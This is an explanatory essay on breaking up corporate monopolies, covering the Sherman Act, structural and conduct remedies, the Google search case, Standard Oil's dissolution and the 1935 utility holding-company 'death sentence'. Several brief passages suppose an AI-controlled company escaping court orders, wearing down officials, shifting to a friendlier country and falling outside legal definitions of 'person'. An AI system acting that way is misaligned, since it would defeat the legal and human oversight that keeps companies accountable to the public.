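# Breaking up entrenched corporate monopolies, from Standard Oil to AI-controlled companies

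## What a break-up is and what it requires

A break-up is an order or settlement that divides one company into separately owned ones. Governments have mostly used break-ups against companies that dominated an industry. The best-known examples are the American companies Standard Oil, an oil refiner whose dissolution the Supreme Court upheld in 1911, and American Telephone and Telegraph, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. In 2000 a trial judge ordered the software company Microsoft to split up, but an appeals court threw the order out a year later.

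All three cases rested on one short statute, the Sherman Act of 1890. The law that grew out of it is called "antitrust" because Congress had trusts in mind. *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*, from the National Archives, describes a trust as an arrangement in which shareholders of several companies transferred their shares to a single set of trustees and received certificates for a portion of the joint profits. The companies stayed separate on paper, but the trustees ran them all.

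### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the act makes it illegal to restrain trade by contract, combination or conspiracy. Taken literally, that would cover much ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the antitrust laws alongside the Department of Justice, gives the example of two people who form a partnership and so stop competing with each other. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, under the "rule of reason" that the Supreme Court adopted in the Standard Oil case.

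Section 2 applies even to a company acting alone. It prohibits monopolizing any part of interstate or foreign trade, attempting to do so, or conspiring with others to do so, and makes each a crime. In 1890 the penalty was a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the offence from a misdemeanor to a felony in 1974, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2020). In the 2023 edition of the Code, the maximum penalty is a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for a person.

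Fines and prison terms don't break up a company, though. Courts get that power from section 4 of the Sherman Act, which gives federal courts jurisdiction to "prevent and restrain" violations and gives government lawyers the duty to bring proceedings "in equity". In equity, a judge orders someone to do something or stop doing it, rather than awarding money or passing sentence. Section 4 doesn't mention dissolving or dividing companies, so every break-up a court has ordered under the act depends on reading "prevent and restrain" broadly enough to include breaking up the offender.

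Congress also left the word "monopolize" undefined, and the courts have settled on a two-part test. The government must first show monopoly power, which is the power to control prices in a market or shut competitors out of it. Many businesses can charge a little more than a perfectly competitive market would allow, and the U.S. Department of Justice has described small amounts of such power as very common and no cause for a lawsuit. Monopoly power must be larger and lasting. The FTC reports that courts typically do not find it in a company with less than half the sales in its market, and are unlikely to find it where new competitors could soon restrain the leader. Much of any trial is therefore spent deciding what the market includes. A company that sells nine-tenths of a city's taxi rides has a much smaller share if the market also includes buses.

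A company may hold monopoly power, and charge monopoly prices, without violating section 2 of the Sherman Act, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. Linkline Communications, Inc.* (2009). The government must prove both that the company has monopoly power and that it won or kept that power by improper means, rather than through a better product, good business judgment or historical accident. The Congressional Research Service (1999) likewise wrote that American law has no concept of "no fault" monopolization.

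Customers pay the same high price whether or not the monopolist cheated, so the rule about size may seem perverse. The usual defence appears in *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report that draws on Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a case against the aluminum producer Alcoa. Hand reasoned that a sole producer may simply have survived a fair contest, and that the law should not urge companies to compete and then punish the one that wins. The report adds that the hope of monopoly profits encourages people to make risky investments. The department withdrew the report in 2009, so it is no guide to later enforcement policy, but the rule itself comes from the courts.

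The rule leaves an honest monopolist's customers with no remedy under section 2, and it requires judges to distinguish competitive conduct from exclusionary conduct, which is often very hard. An exclusive contract can give a supplier the confidence to build a new factory and also deprive a competitor of outlets. Judge Frank Easterbrook, whom the U.S. Department of Justice quoted, thought the big problem was that the two kinds of conduct "look alike".

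### Structural and conduct remedies

Suppose a single railway serves a valley with five coal mines and owns one of them. It leaves the other mines' wagons in sidings until their customers lose patience and buy from the railway's mine. The government sues and wins. What should the judge order?

*Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, a 2026 article on the government's case against Google, lists the standard aims of an antitrust remedy: end the unlawful conduct, keep it from recurring, and reopen the market to competition. A conduct remedy, which courts also call a behavioral remedy, sets rules for how the company behaves without changing its ownership. Here the judge might order the railway to carry every mine's coal at the same rate and in the order the wagons arrive. A structural remedy changes who owns what, so the judge would order the railway to sell its mine. Lawyers call this kind of forced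 sale or separation a divestiture. Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said on the Brookings Institution's *Big Tech monopoly maintenance* podcast that a conduct remedy amounts to "stop doing this or promise to start doing that", while a structural one usually means selling all or part of a business.

The conduct order sounds milder and is easier to write, but the railway still gains whenever a competitor's coal arrives late. It can run short of wagons when the other mines need them, or schedule track repairs for their busiest season. It can even raise the freight rate equally for all five mines, because the money its own mine pays stays within the company. Somebody has to watch for all this, year after year. A speaker at the Brookings Institution (2025) said that monitoring conduct remedies in general takes a lot of labor, burdens the business as well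 as the government, and is easy to work around. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar worry in the 2009 case, which concerned a telephone company that leased lines to the internet providers it competed with. The Court thought that judges who tried to guarantee those providers a fair margin would end up doing the work of a rate-setting agency.

Selling the mine to an unrelated owner removes the railway's motive to favor it, because the railway then earns the same on every ton it carries. But it is still the only railway in the valley and can charge all five mines high rates. To fix that, a judge would have to divide the railway itself, and two companies that each own half of one track do not compete with each other. A break-up produces competition only where the resulting companies can compete, so it matters a great deal where the judge divides the company.

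A sale can also do damage. The mine and the railway may share workshops, managers and a power plant, and a separation that goes badly is hard to reverse. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* argues for conduct remedies on roughly these grounds. Break-ups of complicated companies are hard to design, and the losing company will very probably appeal, which delays the remedy. A judge can bring conduct rules into force sooner and revise them as technology changes, though the article concedes that the judge may then end up as a permanent regulator.

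Scholars disagree about which danger is worse. Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor interviewed for The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust Remedies After Google*, says that break-ups have not been very successful in monopolization cases and have gone better in merger cases. One likely reason is that it is still clear where to divide two companies that merged recently. D'Agostino (2026), a law-journal note, argues by contrast that courts should separate the large technology companies more often, given how mild the remedies against Google were. Arguments from principle will not settle this, and much of the useful evidence comes from what happened to the oil and telephone industries after their break-ups.

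The two kinds of remedy are often used together. The telephone settlement separated the local companies from their parent and also barred the parent from electronic publishing for seven years.

### The course of a government case

A case starts with an investigation. The Antitrust Division can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and oral testimony, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Announces Updates to Civil Investigative Demand Forms*. Staff then decide whether to recommend a suit. Under the department's *Antitrust Division Manual*, the preparations include work by the Division's economists and notice to the company that it may soon be a defendant.

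The case over Google's search engine shows how the later stages work, and *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the dates. The Justice Department and 11 states filed the complaint, the document that states the accusation and opens the lawsuit, in October 2020. Another 38 states and territories filed a similar suit about two months later. Next came discovery, in which each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath, including competitors and customers. The trial on liability, which decides only whether the company broke the law, ran from September to November 2023. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024.

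A separate hearing on the remedy followed in April and May 2025. Hovenkamp thinks this separation helps judges choose better remedies. It also gives the company a second chance to avoid a break-up. Even after a company is found to have broken the law, the government must show a strong causal link between the wrongdoing and the monopoly before a court will divide the company, under a test from the Microsoft case. On September 2, 2025, the judge declined to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser and imposed conduct remedies.

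Either side can then appeal. After the appeals, the court keeps the case open to check that the company obeys. The Google judgment lasts six years and provides for a technical committee of outside experts to help carry it out.

Almost five years passed between the complaint and the decision on remedy, before any appeal. A century earlier, the Standard Oil case took about five years including the appeal. The government sued in 1906, won in the lower court in 1909 and won again in the Supreme Court in 1911, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*.

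The two sides can settle at any stage, usually through a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The company avoids further trials, and the government gets terms with the force of a judgment. If the company later breaks those terms, it violates a court order, which is more serious than breaching a contract.

### How an order binds a company

Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge's order binds only the company it names, the company's officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone who knowingly helps them evade it. These people are bound only if they have actual notice of the order. Disobeying it is contempt of court. The judge can fine the company, often by the day, until it complies, and can jail an officer who has the power to comply and refuses. Past defiance can be punished as criminal contempt, with a fixed fine or prison term. If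 the company will not carry out a sale, the judge can appoint someone else to do it at the company's expense.

A company cannot be jailed, so courts back their fines with the threat of jailing particular people, who would rather sign the papers. Banks, registrars and buyers also have to accept that the judge's order decides who owns what. In ordinary cases everyone takes this for granted.

### Authority, will and leverage

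A break-up requires a legal rule that lets a court or agency order a company divided, and the means to enforce it. A statute alone may not be enough. Congress passed the Sherman Act almost unanimously in 1890 and had not changed its wording by 1895, when the Supreme Court ruled in a case against the E. C. Knight Company. The Court found that the American Sugar Refining Company had not violated the act, although it controlled about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. The justices held that control of manufacture was not control of trade. The National Archives note that the ruling seemed to end federal regulation of trusts.

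Political will is the readiness of officials to start a case and pursue it through years of expense and lobbying. Prosecutors can choose not to enforce an adequate law, and they rarely used the Sherman Act against industrial monopolies in its early years. They can also start a case and then drop it. The Google case began under one president, reached its liability ruling under a second, and reached its remedy after the first had returned to office. A company that expects the next administration to be friendlier has a strong reason to delay.

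Outside leverage is power over a company held by parties it does not control, such as rivals, customers, suppliers and other governments. In the coal valley, the four independent mines can testify about the missing wagons, a steelworks can buy its coal elsewhere, and the state across the border can refuse to let the trains through. Section 7 of the original Sherman Act adds to this leverage by letting anyone sue for three times the loss an illegal monopoly has caused their business. Such pressure can push a company towards a settlement before a court rules.

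These conditions are separate, and having plenty of one may not make up for lacking another. The same questions therefore apply to each case from Standard Oil onward: what rule allowed the division, which officials wanted it and for how long, and who outside the company could make it worse off if it refused.

A break-up order may be harder to enforce against an AI-controlled company, meaning one in which AI systems make the important decisions, whoever owns it on paper. Contempt and the fear of jail work on people, and the people bound by the order might no longer be running the business. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the loss of human oversight, including models that deceive or manipulate, among the acute risks of advanced AI. An AI-controlled company might also wear down the officials who pursue it and depend less on outsiders who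 could put pressure on it.

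## Standard Oil, 1870 to 1911

John D. Rockefeller started refining petroleum in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1865, six years after drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania. *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company*, an early history, describes the industry he entered as barely formed. The industry's main product was kerosene for lamps. In 1870 Rockefeller, his brother William and several associates merged three partnerships into one corporation, the Standard Oil Company of Ohio. By the early 1880s the company and its allies had about nine-tenths of American refining.

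### How the company took over refining

Too many people had gone into oil refining. *The Price of Oil*, The Observatory's reprint of a chapter from journalist Ida Tarbell's critical 1904 history of Standard Oil, reports that American refineries could process about 46,000 barrels a day in 1872, while daily consumption was 15,000. Refiners with idle plants had little to bargain with when Rockefeller offered to buy them out. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911) summarizes the government's later charge that by 1872 his group had acquired all but three or four of the 35 or 40 refineries in Cleveland and had dismantled some of them to hold down output, along with the company's answer.

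Other refiners kept their plants but gave up control of them. In 1875 a group of them joined the Central Association, with Rockefeller as president, and its managers bought all their crude oil, sold all their refined oil and negotiated all their freight. Tarbell describes such bargains in a chapter that The Observatory reprinted as *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*. In 1876 one Cleveland firm agreed with Rockefeller to make only 85,000 barrels a year, although its plant could make 180,000, in return for a share of his railway discounts.

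Those discounts were called rebates. A railway charged a favored shipper the published rate and then returned part of it, usually in secret, so the shipper paid less than its competitors. Under the South Improvement Company, a scheme of 1871 and 1872, members would also have collected a "drawback" on oil that others shipped, so part of the freight a competitor paid would have gone to Standard.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization that thinks the case against Standard was wrongly decided, points out that the scheme never took effect. It also defends the ordinary rebates. Most of a railway's costs are fixed, so a shipper who can promise full trains is worth a discount, and Standard built its own tank cars when the railways were reluctant to. This reasonably explains why a large shipper might pay less to move its own oil. It doesn't explain the secrecy or the drawback, which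 would have rewarded Standard solely for its competitors' shipments.

Pipelines probably gave the company a more lasting advantage. The government alleged that by 1882 Standard controlled the lines from the oil fields to the refineries in Cleveland, Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and the New York area. An independent refiner in any of those places then had to get its crude through a competitor's pipeline or pay more to bring it by rail. Tarbell concluded, in a text reprinted as The Observatory's *Conclusion*, that the company still regulated prices chiefly through its control of transport.

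The government claimed that Standard controlled 90 percent of producing, shipping, refining and selling oil. It was wrong about production, and the Supreme Court accepted that the company controlled very little crude production. The figure is safer for refining, since even the Cato Institute accepts that Standard had as much as 90 percent of capacity in the late nineteenth century. The Court thought control of refining was enough, because a company that buys nearly all the crude has great power over the people who pump it.

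By 1882 the business was spread over dozens of companies in several states. To run them as one, Rockefeller's group used a trust, in which nine trustees held the shares of 40 companies. In the Ohio company, the trustees took 34,993 of the 35,000 shares, and the directors kept the other seven. The trustees could elect anyone, including themselves, as directors of the companies.

### Why the states failed

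State officials took action against Standard long before the federal government did. The Cato Institute, citing the historian Bruce Bringhurst, counts 33 complaints between 1880 and 1911. Ohio's was the most important early complaint, and it seemed to have succeeded for a few months in 1892.

The trust agreement became public only in 1888, when the New York Senate and then Congress investigated the company. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, saw that an Ohio corporation had apparently handed itself over to trustees in New York. He sued in *quo warranto*, a proceeding in which a state demands to know by what right a company uses the powers the state gave it. According to Tarbell's chapter on the case, reprinted by The Observatory as *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, Marcus Hanna, a powerful Ohio Republican and friend of Rockefeller, was among those who pressed Watson to drop the suit. The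 evidence is second-hand and comes from a newspaper correspondent, whose story is in the same chapter as reprinted by PageTutor. He said that Watson let him read Hanna's letter but not copy it.

Standard Oil argued that it had never joined any trust. Its shareholders had signed the agreement as private individuals, about their own property, and the corporation was a separate legal person that had signed nothing. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Standard Oil Co.* in March 1892. It called the separate legal person a useful fiction, which courts should ignore when people use it to hide what they are doing. All the shareholders had signed, and the agreement put the whole business under the trustees' control, so in substance the corporation had signed too. The court found that the agreement aimed to create a virtual monopoly and was void. The judges thought the company's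 claim that it had made oil cheaper might be true, but replied that "it is not wise to trust human cupidity" with such an opportunity.

The court let the company keep its charter but barred it from taking part in the trust. The trustees then announced that they were dissolving the trust, but the federal government later called this a sham. The trust, which had controlled 84 companies, transferred its shares in 64 of them to some of the other 20. The trustees, their families and their associates owned nearly all the stock of the companies that received the shares. The same people continued to run the business. In 1897 another Ohio attorney general began contempt proceedings, arguing that the trust had never really dissolved.

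Rockefeller's group then moved the center of the business to New Jersey, which had changed its law to let corporations own shares in other corporations. In 1899 they amended the charter of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey to let it do almost any kind of business anywhere, and raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million. The company issued about $97 million of its stock in exchange for the shares of the other companies. This made it a holding company, one whose business is to own the shares of other companies, and it now did openly what the trustees had done before.

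Ohio won its case against Standard Oil but couldn't enforce the ruling against the whole combination. Its courts had authority over an Ohio corporation, but not over trustees in New York or refineries in Pennsylvania. Revoking the Ohio charter would have hurt one part of the group and left the rest running. Another state was also willing to license the combination. An AI-run company might similarly try to avoid one country's restrictions by moving to a country willing to license it.

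Texas was tougher. Its antitrust law, set out in *Queen Insurance v. State* (1893), fined offenders $50 for every day of violation and required the attorney general to sue. The main target was the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, which sold Standard's products in the Southwest. Texas won a judgment revoking the company's permit to do business there, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1900. Waters-Pierce then reorganized, falsely denied any tie to Standard and got a new permit. The 1909 decree of the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* lists $274,700 of the company's $400,000 of stock as Standard's. A Texas jury fined Waters-Pierce about $1.6 million in 1907, and the fine survived every appeal.

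So a determined state could punish a Standard company and even expel it, but only within its own borders. State investigations also exposed facts about the company, according to PYMNTS's *The History of the Standard Oil Company—and the State* (2025). The federal complaint of 1906 drew heavily on events in Ohio.

### How the federal government got the power

The Sherman Act had been in force since 1890, but the sugar case of 1895, *United States v. Knight Co*, had made it look useless against manufacturers. In that case the government sought to cancel the deals by which the sugar company had acquired its competitors, and to make it give the shares back. This is close to the remedy that courts later ordered against Standard. Officials already wanted this kind of remedy in the 1890s, but the Supreme Court would not allow it.

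The Court's position changed with the Northern Securities case. In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan, the railway owner James J. Hill and others set up a New Jersey holding company to own two competing railways, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern. Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued the next year. In 1904 the Court ruled by five votes to four that the holding company was an illegal combination, and barred it from voting the railways' shares. Standard had also used a New Jersey holding company since 1899, so its lawyers could see that it was at risk of a similar suit.

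Standard's lawyers answered that the two railways had been real competitors before Morgan and Hill combined them. Standard's companies had belonged to the same group of people for decades, they said, so the New Jersey company had combined nothing that was ever separate. They also cited the sugar case to argue that Congress could not regulate refining inside a state. By 1911 the Court had rejected such readings of the case so often that it declined to discuss the point again.

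In February 1903 Congress passed the Expediting Act, which let the attorney general send important antitrust cases to a panel of circuit judges ahead of other business, with appeals directly to the Supreme Court. That month it also created the Bureau of Corporations, an investigative agency that could compel companies to produce documents and testimony. The bureau's May 1906 report on the transport of oil described secret railway rates that still favored Standard. The government filed its suit six months later.

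Congress also strengthened the law against rebates in 1903. Under that law, Judge Kenesaw Mountain Landis fined the Standard Oil Company of Indiana $29.24 million in August 1907 for accepting illegal rates. He counted each of 1,462 carloads as a separate offense and charged the maximum of $20,000 for each. An appeals court threw out the fine in 1908. It rejected the counting by carload and objected that Landis had set the penalty to suit the wealth of the New Jersey parent, which was not on trial. The Indiana company had only $1 million of capital stock and could not pay such a fine. A suit against the whole group avoided that problem by making the parent a defendant.

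### Who wanted the case

Tarbell's articles ran in *McClure's* magazine from 1902 and did more than anything else to turn the public against the company. The Cato Institute argues that her history was not impartial. Her father had made wooden oil barrels, and she blamed Rockefeller's tank cars for ruining him. Her brother William was treasurer of Pure Oil, one of Standard's chief competitors, and he gave her inside information and checked her drafts. His superior at Pure Oil was a leading witness before the Industrial Commission, a federal inquiry whose findings also added to the demand for prosecution. On this view, Standard's competitors turned to the law because they couldn't beat the company in the market.

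All of that is a good reason to read Tarbell with care, but it is a weaker objection to the lawsuit. The people who know what a monopolist has been doing are usually its competitors, and they nearly always have something to gain. The government also had to prove its case with sworn testimony, against some of the best lawyers in the country. In its answer to the complaint, Standard admitted the 1882 trust, the 1899 transfer of shares to its New Jersey company, and many of the purchases, but disputed what they meant.

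Independent oil producers in Kansas added to the pressure in 1905. Angry at the prices Standard paid them for crude, they got their legislature to pass laws against the company, and a Kansas congressman persuaded the House of Representatives to ask for the federal investigation. Roosevelt did not object to large companies as such and preferred to supervise them, but he had political reasons to listen because Standard was the most hated company in America and had fought his efforts to look into its affairs.

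The case against Standard outlasted Roosevelt's presidency, but the delay did not help the company. William Howard Taft took office on March 4, 1909, and the court's examiner filed the evidence 18 days later. The new administration could easily have settled then, because no court had ruled yet. Instead, it argued the case in April and kept Frank Kellogg, who had led it under Roosevelt, as the government's lawyer. Taft went on to bring more antitrust cases in four years than Roosevelt had in more than seven. Both men were Republicans, and the policy might not have survived under a less sympathetic successor.

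### From the complaint to the ruling

The government filed its complaint on November 15, 1906, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The complaint named the New Jersey company, some 70 other companies and partnerships, and seven men, including the two Rockefellers. Although the New Jersey company was run from New York, the government could sue in Missouri because Waters-Pierce, the company in the Texas cases, was based in the district. The Sherman Act lets a court that has jurisdiction over one defendant summon the others from anywhere in the country, a power no Ohio judge had ever had.

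An examiner began taking evidence in June 1907. The record came to about 12,000 pages and covered nearly 40 years. Four circuit judges heard the arguments in April 1909 and ruled for the government on November 20. The Supreme Court heard the appeal in March 1910, ordered a second argument after a justice died, and announced its decision on May 15, 1911. All the justices agreed that Standard had broken the law.

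Chief Justice Edward White, who wrote the opinion, based his reasoning on the holding company rather than trying to settle every accusation about rebates and price cutting in what he called a "jungle of conflicting testimony". When one corporation gathers so many others, with so much capital, he reasoned, a court may presume that the purpose is to dominate the industry and keep others out, unless the company can show otherwise. He thought Standard's history made the presumption conclusive. The opinion mentions the slow compliance with the Ohio ruling, the gradual absorption of transport, and the group's division of the country into sales districts, each given to one company. Companies that were only parts of an efficient business would have had less reason to keep out of each other's territory.

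White also used the case to settle what the Sherman Act meant. The government argued that the act banned every restraint of trade and left judges no discretion. White replied that "restraint of trade" was an old phrase, and that by 1890 the courts had long allowed limited, reasonable restraints. Because Congress had used the phrase without defining it, he reasoned, it must have expected judges to apply the same standard. He added that a literal reading would destroy the freedom to make contracts. White called his standard the "rule of reason".

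Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard was guilty but objected to nearly everything else in the Court's opinion. In two railway cases of the 1890s, companies had asked the Court to read "unreasonable" into the act, and it had refused, saying that adding the word would be "judicial legislation". Congress had since considered amending the act and decided against it. A Senate committee had warned in 1909 that every defendant would plead that its restraint was reasonable, and that there would be as many rules as there were courts and juries. Harlan expected years of litigation. He also thought the discussion of reasonableness was unnecessary, since the justices all agreed that Standard's conduct was illegal on either reading.

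Harlan had the better historical argument. White claimed that the railway cases had applied the rule of reason all along, but in his Northern Securities dissent he had said that those cases covered all restraints, "whether they were reasonable or unreasonable". White's practical argument is harder to dismiss, since almost any partnership or supply contract restrains somebody. Modern critics have taken up both sides of Harlan's complaint. Alan Meese, in an abstract posted by Sokol, describes the rule as a device for narrowing the Sherman Act to protect freedom of contract. The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust as Anti-Oligarch Policy* (2026) calls the rule "enormously malleable" and accuses federal antitrust enforcers under Donald Trump, and their corporate allies, of exploiting it.

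The opinion's discussion of remedy is shorter and got less attention, but it matters most for later break-ups. White wrote that a court would ordinarily forbid only the illegal acts. Here the combination itself was illegal and would restrain trade as long as it existed, so the court had to dissolve it. After 1911 the government could cite a unanimous judgment that the power to "prevent and restrain" violations included breaking up a company.

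### What the decree ordered

The decree barred the New Jersey company from voting the shares it held in its subsidiaries or influencing them in any other way, and barred the subsidiaries from paying it dividends. It did not require Standard to sell the shares, but it made them nearly worthless to the parent. The only sensible course left was to distribute them to the parent's own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which the decree allowed. A person with 1 percent of the New Jersey company would receive 1 percent of its stake in each subsidiary, so the same people would own all the companies at the start.

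Another section of the decree, evidently written with the events after 1892 in mind, forbade the companies to recombine. It ruled out trustees, certificates that represented shares in several of the companies, transfers of one company's business to another, and "any similar device". It also prohibited agreements among them on prices or output. Standard's lawyers protested that this might stop separate pipeline companies from joining their lines for the public's convenience. The Supreme Court answered that normal, lawful contracts were still allowed. Harlan feared that the companies would take this as permission to cooperate as long as they did so reasonably.

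The Supreme Court changed the decree in two ways that helped the company. The lower court had given the defendants 30 days to comply and barred them from interstate commerce until they did. The Court extended the deadline because it thought 30 days too short for such a complicated business. It also removed the trade ban, the harshest pressure in the decree, because a sudden stop in the supply of Standard's oil could seriously injure the public.

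The revised decree in *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 1911) gave the company six months from June 21, 1911, or until December 21, to comply. The court could extend the deadline, and it kept the case open so that it could enforce the order.

Accounts differ on how many companies came out of the breakup, but the best count is 34. The decree names 37 subsidiaries as members of the combination, or 38 companies with the New Jersey parent. One of the 37, Standard Oil of Iowa, had already gone out of existence. Three others are missing from the decree's list of shareholdings. The Corsicana Refining Company was a partnership, and Standard controlled the Manhattan and Security oil companies "by the ownership of its stock or otherwise". That leaves 33 subsidiaries whose shares the parent could distribute, or 34 companies with the parent,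 which is very likely how the common figures arose. The court also dismissed the case against a different set of 33 companies.

### A monopoly that was already losing ground

According to the Cato Institute, Standard's share of refining had fallen below 70 percent by the time of the ruling. The institute concludes that competition was already achieving what the government wanted from the court. It gives no source for the figure, and older statistics only partly confirm it. PageTutor's *Business of Standard Oil Company and Other Refiners* reprints a table from the Industrial Commission's report of 1900, in which Standard had between 81 and 84 percent of domestic sales of oil products from 1894 to 1898. That share was below 90 percent, but it rose slightly over those years, so any fall below 70 percent must have come after 1898.

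A fall of that kind is plausible because the industry changed so much. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) shows that American crude output more than tripled between 1899 and 1909, and much of the new oil came from places where Standard had no old pipelines to protect it. The great strike of 1901 was at Spindletop, near Beaumont in southeast Texas, and the companies that became Texaco and Gulf grew out of it. The government's complaint mentions other new fields in California, Kansas, Oklahoma and the Indian Territory. The Cato Institute mistakenly names West Texas as the crucial discovery, but drillers did not find much oil there until the 1920s.

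Standard's output appears to have grown even as its market share fell. Williamson and his co-authors' index of refined output more than doubled over the same decade. If Standard's share fell from about 84 percent to 70 percent, it was still refining nearly twice as much oil by the end. The comparison is rough because one figure is for domestic sales and the other is for refining. Even so, a company with two-thirds or more of the market was at least twice the size of all its competitors combined, and courts today would usually consider that share enough for monopoly power.

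Texas's hostility to Standard probably gave Texaco and Gulf some of the room they needed to grow. The state had spent years suing Waters-Pierce, and its antitrust law made it dangerous for Standard to operate openly at Spindletop. Standard was there anyway through the Security Oil Company, which had a refinery at Beaumont, but it could not buy up the field as it had bought up Cleveland. Although Ohio could not dissolve the trust, the state suits look less like failures if Texas helped create the competitors that the Cato Institute credits to the market.

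Standard was broken up because a federal court could reach every company in the group and two successive presidents were willing to use it. These competitors did not force Standard to give in. It fought the case for four and a half years and never agreed to a settlement, and its customers still needed its oil so badly that the Supreme Court was unwilling to interrupt the supply. Outsiders mattered mainly as witnesses and as a political constituency. Standard's market share might well have kept falling without the case, but competition had not weakened the New Jersey company's control of its subsidiaries. In 1909 the circuit judges found that the whole group still traded as "a single person".

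## Break-ups by statute and by occupying powers, 1933 to 1952

The Standard Oil ruling condemned one holding company but left holding companies legal. Over the next two decades, promoters used them to take control of the country's electricity and gas suppliers. Sixteen groups generated 76.4 percent of the electricity from privately owned plants between 1929 and 1932, and three groups generated 44.5 percent, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

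An antitrust suit would have done little against most of these groups. A local electricity company usually has a lawful monopoly in its own area, so a group that owned one in Oregon and another in Florida wasn't preventing competition between them. Congress therefore wrote a separate law to break up the groups.

### How a few people controlled so much

Suppose a local electricity company has $100 million of capital, half from bonds, which carry no vote, and half from shares. Anyone can control it by buying slightly more than half of the shares, for about $25 million. The owner puts those shares into a holding company and finances it the same way, with $12.5 million of bonds and $12.5 million of shares. Control of the holding company, and so of the electricity company, then costs about $6.25 million. A second holding company on top of the first lowers the cost to about $1.56 million, and a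 third to about $390,000.

The borrowing also made the upper companies fragile. Suppose the electricity company pays an 8 percent dividend and the holding companies pay 6 percent on their bonds. The first holding company receives $2 million, pays $750,000 in interest and has $1.25 million left for its shareholders. Half of that goes to the second holding company, which owes only $187,500 in interest. If the electricity company halves its dividend, the first holding company has $250,000 left after interest. The second receives $125,000 and defaults, even though the electricity company is still profitable.

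In the Depression this happened on a large scale. The SEC staff reported that excessive debt was the primary cause of 53 holding company bankruptcies between 1929 and 1936, and that another 23 holding companies defaulted on interest payments. Holding companies also hurt customers by selling engineering and management services to the utilities they controlled, in some instances at profits of more than 300 percent of cost. State commissions regulated the local utility's rates but had little power over a parent company in another state. Ohio had faced much the same difficulty with Standard Oil's trustees in New York.

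### The "death sentence"

The FTC investigated the industry for seven years and filled 101 volumes. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish most of the holding companies, and the U.S. Congress gave him most of what he wanted in the *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*. Section 11, which opponents called the "death sentence", required the SEC to start dividing the groups as soon as practicable after January 1, 1938. A registered holding company could keep one integrated system, meaning a set of connected utilities in a single region, and any other businesses that reasonably served it. It could keep additional systems only if they were nearby, could not stand alone without substantial loss, and did not make the group too large to manage or regulate well.

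The section also limited the pyramid to two layers of holding companies. In the example above, the SEC would have had to remove the third company, and could have removed the second if it complicated the structure unnecessarily.

Congress had already settled many of the questions that took up the Standard Oil trial. The SEC had to hold a hearing before it issued an order, but it did not have to prove monopoly power or misconduct. The main issue was whether the group's properties belonged together. A company then had one year to comply, which the SEC could extend by another year. If the company refused, a court could take possession of its assets and appoint the SEC as trustee with power to sell them.

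Under the act, the SEC could also treat any person with a controlling influence over a utility as a holding company, however few shares that person owned. But the act defined "person" as an individual or a company, so it would not clearly cover an AI system that made a utility's decisions.

The industry fought the bill in what the historian Michael Parrish, quoted by the SEC staff, called "the most bitter legislative battle" of Roosevelt's first term. A House committee rewrote the bill so that the holding companies would survive under regulation, and the House passed that version. The Senate had kept the death sentence, and the exception for additional systems was part of the compromise between the two chambers. A Senate committee under Hugo Black found that utility companies had paid for thousands of telegrams against the bill, some signed with the names of people who knew nothing about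 them. Few antitrust laws have dealt as directly with a company's power to wear down its regulators as the final act, which barred registered holding companies from contributing to any candidate or party and required their lobbyists to file monthly accounts of their spending.

The companies then went to court, and most did not register until 1938. That March the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in a case against the Electric Bond and Share Company, one of the largest groups. The government had chosen to litigate this requirement because it was the easiest part of the act to defend. Time magazine called it a "harmless clause" and reported that the SEC then put off the harder work of dividing the groups. When the SEC finally asked the companies for their own plans, most interpreted section 11 in whatever way required the least change.

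In 1942 the SEC ordered the North American Company to keep only one system, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court rejected claims that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce and had taken property without due process. In November 1946 it also upheld the SEC's power to dissolve a holding company altogether. The statute spared the government from proving wrongdoing, but its central provision was not safe from constitutional attack until these rulings, 11 years after it was enacted.

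According to the SEC staff, the commission had largely finished dividing and simplifying the groups by 1952, though some of the biggest took longer. The number of registered holding companies fell from more than 200 in the late 1930s to about 20 in the late 1950s. Somewhat fewer companies than that disappeared, because a group that shrank to a single state could usually claim an exemption and leave the register. Several hundred exempt holding companies still existed in 1995.

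Congress wanted the 1935 act to make utility companies small and simple enough for the states to regulate. Competition was not the aim, and the act created little of it because the separated utilities were still local monopolies. In 1995 the SEC's chairman wrote that the old abuses had all but disappeared, though he gave part of the credit to the other securities laws. The SEC had already recommended repeal in the early 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, Congress exempted some new kinds of power producers in 1978 and 1992 and repealed the act in 2005.

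### IG Farben

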